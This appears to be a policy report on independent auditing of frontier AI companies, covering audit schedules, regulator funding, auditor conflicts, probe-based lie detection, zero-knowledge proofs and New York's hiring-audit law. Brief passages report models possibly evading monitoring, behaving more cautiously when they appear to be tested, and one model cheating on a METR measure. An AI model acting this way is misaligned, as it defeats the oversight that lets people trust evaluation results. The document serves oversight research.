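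In December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Because the companies share a hiring deadline, none has to hire an auditor alone. But no rule links the audit to a release, so each company can launch its next model while the auditor is still working.

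### Audits that don't hold up a release

An auditor who examines the company as a whole doesn't have to delay the release of any particular model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of audit that a company's own auditors could do, and the comparison mostly applies to outside auditors too.

| What the auditor examines | Delay to releases | How fast the findings go out of date |
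|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities and safeguards | High | Fast |
| Surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring | Medium | More slowly |
| Governance, such as who can stop a release | Low | Slowest |

By one estimate, major releases are about 110 days apart, so a four-week test before each one would take a quarter of that time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5. A company's governance changes much less often, and a yearly audit can cover it without holding up releases. However, a company with excellent procedures may still have built a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed, and finding it requires testing the model.

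Brundage and colleagues therefore propose auditing on several schedules. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated checks to detect changes in between. Because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

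Continuous auditing saves time at release because the auditors already know the company and its systems. It can also answer questions that a short test cannot. For example, METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models were becoming safer or merely better at evading the company's monitoring. METR said a traditional test before release could not settle this because answering the question required deep access to internal systems.

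In Krywko's article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, objects that auditors who stay for months may become too friendly with the staff. He also wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it can't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, replies that random samples do not help anyone anticipate new problems. Watching a model in ordinary use is therefore a poor substitute for planned tests of what it could do.

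Another drawback is that continuous auditors see far more of the company's secrets, so a developer that accepts them shortens the wait but increases the risk of leaks. Better protection for secrets could therefore reduce delays indirectly, by making developers more willing to let auditors in early.

### Testing during training

Evaluators can also start before the model is finished. In its GPT-5 report, METR said developers would ideally assess some dangers before or during training, because a model can do harm inside the company before its release. According to Ticong, Anthropic has given government researchers models at several stages of development and used their findings to improve its defences.

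Results from testing an early version of a model may not apply to the final one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says open-ended outside tests are most valuable on models that closely resemble what the company will release, since an unfinished model can have quirks that later disappear. But it also says reviews of the testing methods work best early, while the developer can still change them.

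A sensible schedule would put the slow work first. Evaluators could spend three weeks developing tests and looking for hidden abilities on an early checkpoint, then one week repeating the most important tests on the final model. In the example above, this would reduce the cost of delay from $385 million to about $96 million. If the final model behaved very differently from the checkpoint, the evaluators would need more time, and the developer would have to agree to that in advance.

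OpenAI has moved some of its own checks earlier. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted internal use. Outside evaluators could work during that period, when a delay would inconvenience employees but would not necessarily postpone the release to customers.

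## Shortages of auditors and of government capacity

Earlier and longer testing would need more evaluators, and there may not be enough of them. Neither encryption nor protection from lawsuits would fix a shortage of evaluators.

### What the overseers have

The US government tests models through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress gives CAISSI $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A temporary loan raised its funding to about $15 million in 2026. The think tank IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so $10 million would pay for about 28 employees and leave almost nothing for computing.

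| Overseer | Size | How it gets access |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million a year from Congress | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year; over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Developers' goodwill |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and policy specialists | Legal power to demand documents and evaluate models |
| METR | Donations; six people embedded at Anthropic | Agreements with each developer |

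OpenAI had about 4,000 employees in 2025, and the Wall Street Journal reported that their stock awards averaged about $1.5 million each. CAISI's yearly appropriation would cover six awards of that size.

Only the EU's AI Office can legally require access. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and to request access to the model through an interface or to its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has no such power. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from the centre's parent agency, NIST, describes the centre's arrangements with developers as voluntary too.

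HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute an additional £120 million. The same package includes up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory. At face value, the two companies are offering more to this laboratory than the government is adding to the institute that tests their models, although the credits will cost the companies less than their face value to provide.

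American plans are smaller. In June a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). IFP estimates that the centre needs $26 million to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre with its own high-security computers, which would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up.

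### Finding people who can do the work

Money alone will not produce auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because people can't audit work they don't understand. He also said that documents are useless, however many there are, if auditors can't talk to the staff. This makes the work hard to give to junior auditors, who may not know what to ask.

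The government struggles to pay such people enough. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 in its estimate, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, but says senior researchers would need more. The House bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre can hire. Still, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the UK institute has attracted top technical staff despite paying less than companies do, and has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release.

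Security clearance requirements further reduce the number of people who can evaluate models. Tests of whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon may involve classified information. An American clearance can take many months and is generally open only to citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. NIST limits the centre's own role to unclassified evaluations and has it work with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies. This avoids some of the hiring problem but makes the centre depend on other agencies for some of the most dangerous subjects.

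Many of the people with the skills to audit AI developers have ties to them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

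Excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few experts. A more practical rule would bar people from auditing a company if they or a close relative recently worked there or own shares in it. In a small field, even that rule would leave noticeably fewer auditors for each company. For example, if three members of a ten-person team had recently left Anthropic, only seven could work on an audit of Anthropic.

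Some problems would remain even with unlimited staff. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, gave models identical tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab. The differences were small on average, but they could make a model look safer in a test than in ordinary use. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt said the field does not really know how to solve this.

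### Who CAISSI answers to

The American centre also has trouble showing that it is independent. In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites the news site The Information, which quoted a White House official blaming the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

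The centre has no permanent leader. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its safety reports. Critics worry that officials could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others told ABC News that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

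No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. But when the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check, and fewer people believe a clean result. Its official duties can also conflict. NIST says it should evaluate American models for dangers, guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure American dominance of international standards. An official could find it awkward to announce a serious flaw in an American model while promoting it abroad.

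Political control may also make developers less willing to cooperate. After the June export controls on two of Anthropic's models, a company might hesitate to show its weaknesses to testers who report to the people making such decisions, even if the testers protect its files well. A separate agency with a fixed-term director and a duty to publish would reduce this worry, though some companies would object to the duty to publish even more than to political control.

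### Willingness or capacity?

People in the field have disagreed about whether developers or auditors are holding audits back. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in 2024, critics asked in an online discussion why it had not committed to strong outside audits. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, replied that no third party seemed able to perform one, and that METR had said it was not doing so. To him, an audit therefore felt like "a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition". Anthropic had promised to seek comments from outside experts and was funding new evaluators.

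Another participant objected that METR had lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation and had worked under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic could have offered better terms.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, accepted part of Hatfield-Dodds's argument, acknowledging that METR could not promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice. But she thought developers' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck, especially for work that needs few people, such as reviewing a safety policy, going through a checklist, or placing a METR employee inside a company to observe. She added that if a developer signed up and METR then ran out of staff, METR would probably say publicly that the developer had done its part.

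Later events mostly support Barnes on the lighter work. In 2026 METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and put a team inside the company, much as Barnes had suggested. METR had gained experience by then, but it could not have done either without Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic also declined to give the UK institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A lack of British capacity is unlikely to explain that decision, because the institute is the best-funded government tester in the table.

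The staff time also seems manageable. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of two and a half people working for 11 weeks, or 27.5 weeks of work. Doing the same study at six companies twice a year would take 330 weeks of work a year, or about seven full-time staff. Finding seven people with the right skills is hard, but that doesn't justify an industry-wide delay.

Hatfield-Dodds has a better case on strong audits. METR's study examined one question and relied on data Anthropic chose to provide. Brundage and colleagues found that the levels of audit that try to rule out deliberate deception still need new technical methods. Those audits would also need people at each company for years. If several states and Congress required them at once, there would probably be too few auditors. A developer that says it cannot find an auditor is more believable if it has already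 accepted simpler reviews.

### What queries and computing power can replace

An auditor with plenty of queries and computing power may need to see less of the model. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues measured how far this exchange can go. They represented the auditor as a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task:

1. Choose what the auditor wants to measure, and a score for how well it does.
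2. Give the probe some access (ℓ), from the model's answer alone to the activations in each of its layers.
3. Set the amount of data (n), meaning how many queries or replies the probe can use.
4. Set the computing power (p), represented by the number of parameters in the probe.
5. Train probes of several designs for each combination and keep the best score, P(ℓ, n, p).
6. Connect the combinations with equal scores, like the contour lines on a map.

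The auditor can trade access for queries if the same contour line joins a point with much access and few queries to one with little access and many queries. This trade is impossible if no number of queries is enough to reach the line without access.

**Fairness.** The auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average for group 1 − average for group 2 |

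If a lender's model gives one group an average approval score of 0.60 and another 0.45, the gap is 0.15. The team trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and allowed between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With a moderately large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the models' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on a model's answers.

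In the manipulation test, a dishonest developer received one input but returned the model's response to another, chosen to reverse the answer while keeping the model's confidence about the same. The score was the chance that the probe would rank a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Across 1,500 small models, a probe given only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, however many queries or parameters it had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Going beyond about 100 queries per model helped little, and a larger probe rarely helped. Access mattered more than the number of queries or the probe's size, but even full access raised the average only to about 0.7.

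In the last task, the probe had to detect whether a reply was a lie, after training on cases in which the instructions had told the model to deceive. The task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the same score, averaged across the models.

| | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

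Nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More data often made this worse, and more access did too for some kinds of lies, perhaps because the probes had fit the details of one kind of lie too closely.

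### A bargain over access

In a fairness audit, a regulator can make up for having less access to a model by sending it more queries, but in a lie-detection audit, the access it needs depends on the accuracy it wants. For an accuracy of 0.90, 3,000 replies would be enough on average, without any internal access. For 0.95, the developer would have to give the regulator access to one layer of the model. If the concern is that the developer is substituting answers, extra queries would not make up for a lack of internal access.

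How well more data makes up for less access also varies between models. A probe that read only the text scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's. More data could make up for the missing layers only on Mistral's model. A law that set one level of access for every developer could therefore require too much from some and too little from others.

These results are a better guide to the method than to exact terms. The fairness and manipulation experiments used tiny models, and the lie detectors were trained on replies already labelled true or false, which a real auditor may not have. A cleverer auditor might also do better with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights, incident logs or staff.

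Cryptography may work better than the probe for detecting substituted answers, because a zero-knowledge proof would establish whether an answer had been substituted, while the probe could only provide an estimate from the activations. A developer could then keep its internals private without weakening that check. For lie detection, an enclave could run the probe on one layer and release only the result.

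The bargain also moves costs to the overseer, who has to pay for the extra queries a developer offers instead of access and analyse the answers. A well-funded institute could do this, but a centre with $10 million a year might not be able to. The developer could supply the computing power itself, but it would then control a resource that the auditor needs. Paying into a common fund would give it less control.

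### Building capacity

Fees on developers could pay for much of this. If six developers split equally the $84 million that IFP recommends for the American centre, each would pay $14 million a year. Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992 in return for faster reviews. A similar arrangement for AI could also shorten delays, though the regulator might feel pressure to please the companies that fund it.

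The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to companies and collect fees from developers. Assigning auditors would reduce the pressure on them to please the companies that now choose them. But the fee system is opt-in, so a developer that dislikes the arrangement could stay out unless a law or its customers made participation worthwhile.

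Accreditation means checking that auditors are competent and independent before they start. It could help developers find a suitable auditor and help the public judge the audit's results. California's planned register, Virginia's study of licences and the licensed reviewers in the FRONTIER Act are steps towards it. But licensing does not create expertise, so only a few large firms might qualify if the requirements are strict, and firms that have never tested a frontier model might qualify if they are loose. Regulators could start with separate licences for narrower jobs, such as checking security or testing for biological risks, so that no firm has to be good at everything. They would also need to check how auditors protect secrets, given METR's security incidents.

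Shared tools save each evaluator from building the same tests. Nonprofits already use the UK institute's software. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks it made with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so an independent evaluator should check the test before anyone uses it to compare Meta's models with its rivals'.

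IFP expects good tests to last for years before they need major changes, which would let staff move from building tests to running them. That may be optimistic, because cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made METR's standard measure unreliable. Running tests also takes skill, since evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see how it reached its answers.

Training takes the longest. IFP suggests fellowships, temporary staff from other agencies, and a foundation through which industry and charities could support the centre. New auditors also need practice on real models and company records, which only developers can provide. A developer concerned about the shortage could let each experienced evaluator bring a trainee.

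## Whether privacy-preserving audits could give false assurance

When good auditors are scarce, companies may settle for bad audits, and some may find a bad audit more useful than none. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu accept that audits can help people understand opaque AI systems, but argue that a poorly designed audit is at best meaningless and at worst can draw attention away from a harm or even excuse it. Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices* reports their view that audits will not hold anyone accountable without common standards for each stage of development and use.

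In an early example, the hiring-software company HireVue announced in January 2021 that an outside audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness. The auditor had examined only one use of the software, a ready-made test for early-career candidates. HireVue made readers accept restrictions before downloading the report, but those who did could see how little it covered. In a privacy-preserving audit, readers may get only a result and a proof that the calculation was correct.

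### How a valid proof can mislead

A zero-knowledge proof stops a developer from lying about a calculation, but the developer can still choose a convenient calculation to prove. If the public is worried that a model could help with cyberattacks, the developer might prove that the model refuses 99% of plainly worded requests for help, even though real attackers would disguise theirs.

The developer can also choose which version to test. It might prove the result for a model with strict safety training and then sell businesses a looser one. The fingerprint in the proof identifies the tested model, but customers can't tell whether they are using that model unless the answers they receive also come with proofs.

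A company that picks the test data can leave out the hard cases, and a company that picks the auditor can avoid anyone likely to insist on them. It can then announce a narrow result as a general one, as HireVue did. Technical problems can also remain even when the cryptography is sound. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that some schemes can certify a model that behaves differently in use.

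### What a benchmark proof leaves unsaid

Suppose a developer called Rowan tests a model on 1,000 short-answer questions about dangerous biology. The model gets 180 right, or 18%, which is below the 20% limit in Rowan's safety policy. Rowan publishes a valid proof of the score and announces that cryptographers can now confirm that its assistant is safe.

The proof confirms the score but leaves open most of what a customer or regulator would want to know about the assistant.

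| Question about the assistant | Why the proof does not answer it |
|---|---|
| Do customers use this model? | Rowan may have changed the model since the test |
| What can it do with tools? | The assistant can search the web and run code, but the model in the test could not |
| What could a persistent user get from it? | The model had one try at each question |
| Does a low score mean low risk? | The questions may test facts when practical advice matters more |
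| How did it do on other tests? | Rowan does not have to publish them |

Someone who can recognise a right answer can ask again. If each try had an independent 18% chance of success, five tries would produce a right answer to about 63% of the questions (1 − 0.82⁵ ≈ 0.63). The real figure would be lower, because models tend to repeat their mistakes, but probably still above Rowan's limit.

Rowan could also keep testing until it got lucky. Suppose its next model would get 22% of all questions of this kind right, which is over the limit. On a random set of 1,000 questions, it would still score 20% or less about 6.7% of the time. If Rowan drew 20 different sets and published only the best result, its chance of passing would be

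1 − 0.933²⁰ ≈ 75%

The published proof would be valid, but nobody outside Rowan would know about the other 19 tests. A register of every test would reveal them.

### Stronger guarantees

Some cryptographers have tried to take these choices away from the developer. Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *AudiFair*, propose a fairness audit with four guarantees:

- The auditor does not learn how the model works.
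- A dishonest developer cannot get an unfair model through the audit without the auditor noticing.
- The developer can complete the audit before release, without using real customers or their data.
- Neither side can manipulate the test data.

The system combines zero-knowledge proofs, a commitment that fixes the model under test, and a joint coin toss. In a simple version of the coin toss, the developer and the auditor each pick a secret number and publish a fingerprint of it. They then reveal both numbers and add them. Neither can change its number after seeing the other's, so neither controls the total. They can then use the total to generate random test cases.

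Masserova and colleagues tried this on several kinds of model. For a model made of 100 small decision trees and a test with 10,000 cases, the proof took 42 seconds to produce and 2 seconds to check. A bank could plausibly use such a model to screen loan applications, but it is far smaller than the models behind chatbots.

Luck and colleagues argue more generally that a certificate should cover how a model will do on new cases of the same kind, as well as on those in the audit. They define this requirement mathematically and prove that audits following their template will meet it.

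These guarantees still depend on people's choices, not just on cryptography. Someone has to choose a measure of fairness, and a lender that approves men and women at the same rate may still reject a larger share of the women who would have repaid than of the men who would have. The test cases also have to resemble the people the model will be used to assess. A certificate based on applicants in New York may mean little if the company starts using the model in Texas. Because *AudiFair* certifies a model before release, someone must later check that the company is using the certified model.

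Random tests are also a poor way to find rare dangers. If a chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer to one request in 100,000, a random test with 10,000 requests will miss the problem about 90% of the time. At a billion requests a day, the chatbot would give 10,000 harmful answers, and it might give many more if attackers worked out which requests to send. An auditor concerned about attacks therefore needs to search deliberately for failures as well as sample ordinary use.

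### New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates the software's selection rate for each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

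*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early study of the results. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers that were hiring in the city at the time, only 14 had published an audit. The sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides weaker evidence about lower-paid jobs.

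Nobody could tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides whether its software is covered. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers with identical software can reach different answers. When the research team wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which a missing report is not evidence of a violation. Dye's model of disclosure describes the same situation, since an employer hiding a bad audit looks the same as one that has no software covered by the law.

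The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a related study, people who work in auditing said that many of the tools on sale, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. A company could be fined at most about $547,500 a year for this, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. The 2024 study could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but its findings are what we would expect if they were.

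By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) could find only 44 public audit reports, covering 116 audits. The reports also vary in what they can show. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026) used 95,715 records of past applications because the firm had not yet started using the tool. Checking a tool before launch is sensible, but it cannot show how recruiters will use the scores. PwC also reserved the right to argue that the law does not cover its tool.

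The city did little to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its efforts "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed audits from 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. All 32 companies had already published audits, so the agency's review did not cover employers that had published none.

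The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells audits of this kind, report that the agency fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The agency may become stricter, since it has gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them.

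Better privacy technology would have done little to make this law more effective. A zero-knowledge proof could have confirmed the arithmetic in the 18 published reports but not produced the missing ones. Employers decided whether the law applied to them, and the city rarely checked. A law that required frontier developers to publish proofs could fail in the same way if each developer decided which of its models were covered.

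### Privacy technology as a shield

The legal scholar Michael Veale, who helped design a private method of contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic, has criticised large platforms for using confidentiality technology to deflect scrutiny. In 2020 he argued that Apple and Google's version of contact tracing showed that their power came from controlling people's phones. This control lets a company learn from people and influence what they do, while truthfully saying that it never saw anyone's personal data. Veale later described similar claims in online advertising as "confidentiality washing".

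*PETs and AI* (De Cristofaro, Shrishak and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2025 seminar on this problem, in which Veale took part. Participants warned that companies can use privacy technology to look compliant while avoiding real accountability. One participant, Seda Gürses, described Amazon's Sidewalk network. In 2021 Amazon remotely turned customers' Echo and Ring devices into shared internet gateways, which now cover 90% of the US population. Privacy technology limited what the network revealed about the owners. But Amazon also decided how other manufacturers had to implement that technology, which made them more dependent on its cloud services.

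Something similar could happen with audits if a developer built a secure testing platform and asked every auditor to use it. Even if the platform protected both sides' secrets perfectly, the developer could still decide which models to offer and which calculations to allow. This is less of a worry when an outside body runs the platform, or when anyone can inspect and run the software. For example, Anthropic has published the code for its FlashProve system, though a developer using it would still choose what to prove.

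### Whether the science is ready for sealed verdicts

An auditor can give a useful one-word verdict when everyone agrees on the test behind it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the study of how humans might lose control of AI is far from such agreement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to pass the tests. Most of the companies' safety claims are also too vague to prove or disprove.

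Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should spend less effort verifying claims and more producing evidence, and publish as much of it as they can. AI companies could then learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to try it themselves. At present they do this mainly through public reports, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Independent scientists, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

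Cotra admits that full openness is impossible. The report on the Hugging Face attack, which Cotra helped write, explained the investigators' methods but left out their prompts and code. Sharing safety work in such detail also conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's November report, that the details could speed up its rivals.

The argument is strongest against verdicts on broad questions, such as whether a model is safe to release, when the evidence is kept secret. An expert who disagrees with such a verdict needs to see the evidence to say where it went wrong. The argument is weaker against a proof that a developer used no more than an agreed amount of computing power, since people can agree on what that means before anyone measures it. Proofs need precisely defined claims, and Cotra complains that companies make too few such claims about safety.

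### The case for a narrow proof

Like a privacy-preserving audit, a company's unverified promise keeps the evidence hidden. *Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) notes that confidential data and secret models already weaken accountability, and proposes producing proofs throughout the development and use of an AI system so that outsiders can check at least some of the company's claims. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a summary of similar work, which argues that zero-knowledge proofs can give stronger guarantees than third-party auditing. This is true of calculations, since a human auditor can make mistakes or go easy on a client, but not of the choice of what to calculate, which still needs someone's judgement.

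In some cases, a privacy-preserving audit may be the only possible audit. A government will not show a developer its classified questions about nuclear weapons, and American and Chinese companies are unlikely to let each other read their weights. Refusing a narrow audit in these cases would leave the public with no outside check.

A simple calculation shows how a narrow audit can be useful and misleading at once. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 70% chance that a model is safe enough to use. A narrow test passes 95% of safe models, but also 60% of unsafe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is safe rises to

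(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 79%

Suppose the customer mistakes this for a thorough audit that passes only 5% of unsafe models. The same calculation, with 0.05 in place of 0.6, gives 98%. The test justified an increase of 9 percentage points, and the other 19 are false assurance.

A regulator gains something by accepting a narrow test, such as a benchmark proof, as a first step, but may lose more than it gains if the test replaces an inspection. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audits in finance, environmental protection and health, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold anyone accountable for algorithms and that much depends on the institutions around them. New York lacked one such institution, an agency that looked for employers that had published nothing.

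### What an audit report should disclose

A reader can tell a useful narrow audit from audit-washing only by knowing how the parties arranged the audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) recommends formally evaluating auditors and legally requiring disclosure of the key parts of audit findings for peer review. For a privacy-preserving audit, the most important disclosures would be the following.

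| Disclosure | What the report should state | What its absence could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The exact claim, the model version, the tools it had, and when the result stops applying | A test of a different system from the one customers use |
| Access | What the auditor saw, asked for and did not get | A conclusion based on the developer's own summary |
| Redactions | How much the developer removed, why, and whether it affected the conclusions | Bad news among the trade secrets |
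| Choice of question | Who chose the test and the data, and how many tests the developer ran | Nineteen unpublished tests |
| Payment | Who paid, and any free services, shares or job offers | An auditor with a reason to be kind |

By this standard, METR's November report on Anthropic does well despite its heavy redactions, because METR described most of the gaps and disclosed a possible conflict of interest. Readers still cannot verify the conclusions, but they know roughly how far to trust them. By contrast, anyone can verify the score in Rowan's proof, but readers don't know what Rowan left out.

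Disclosures can be false too, so an auditor should sign them and a regulator should check some of them. They would reveal little that a developer needs to keep secret. A rival gains nothing from knowing who chose the questions, how many tests were run, or what the auditor was paid. Describing a redaction can occasionally reveal part of the secret, as METR found. But a developer that agrees to a private audit and then refuses to disclose who chose the test would have little basis for citing confidentiality.
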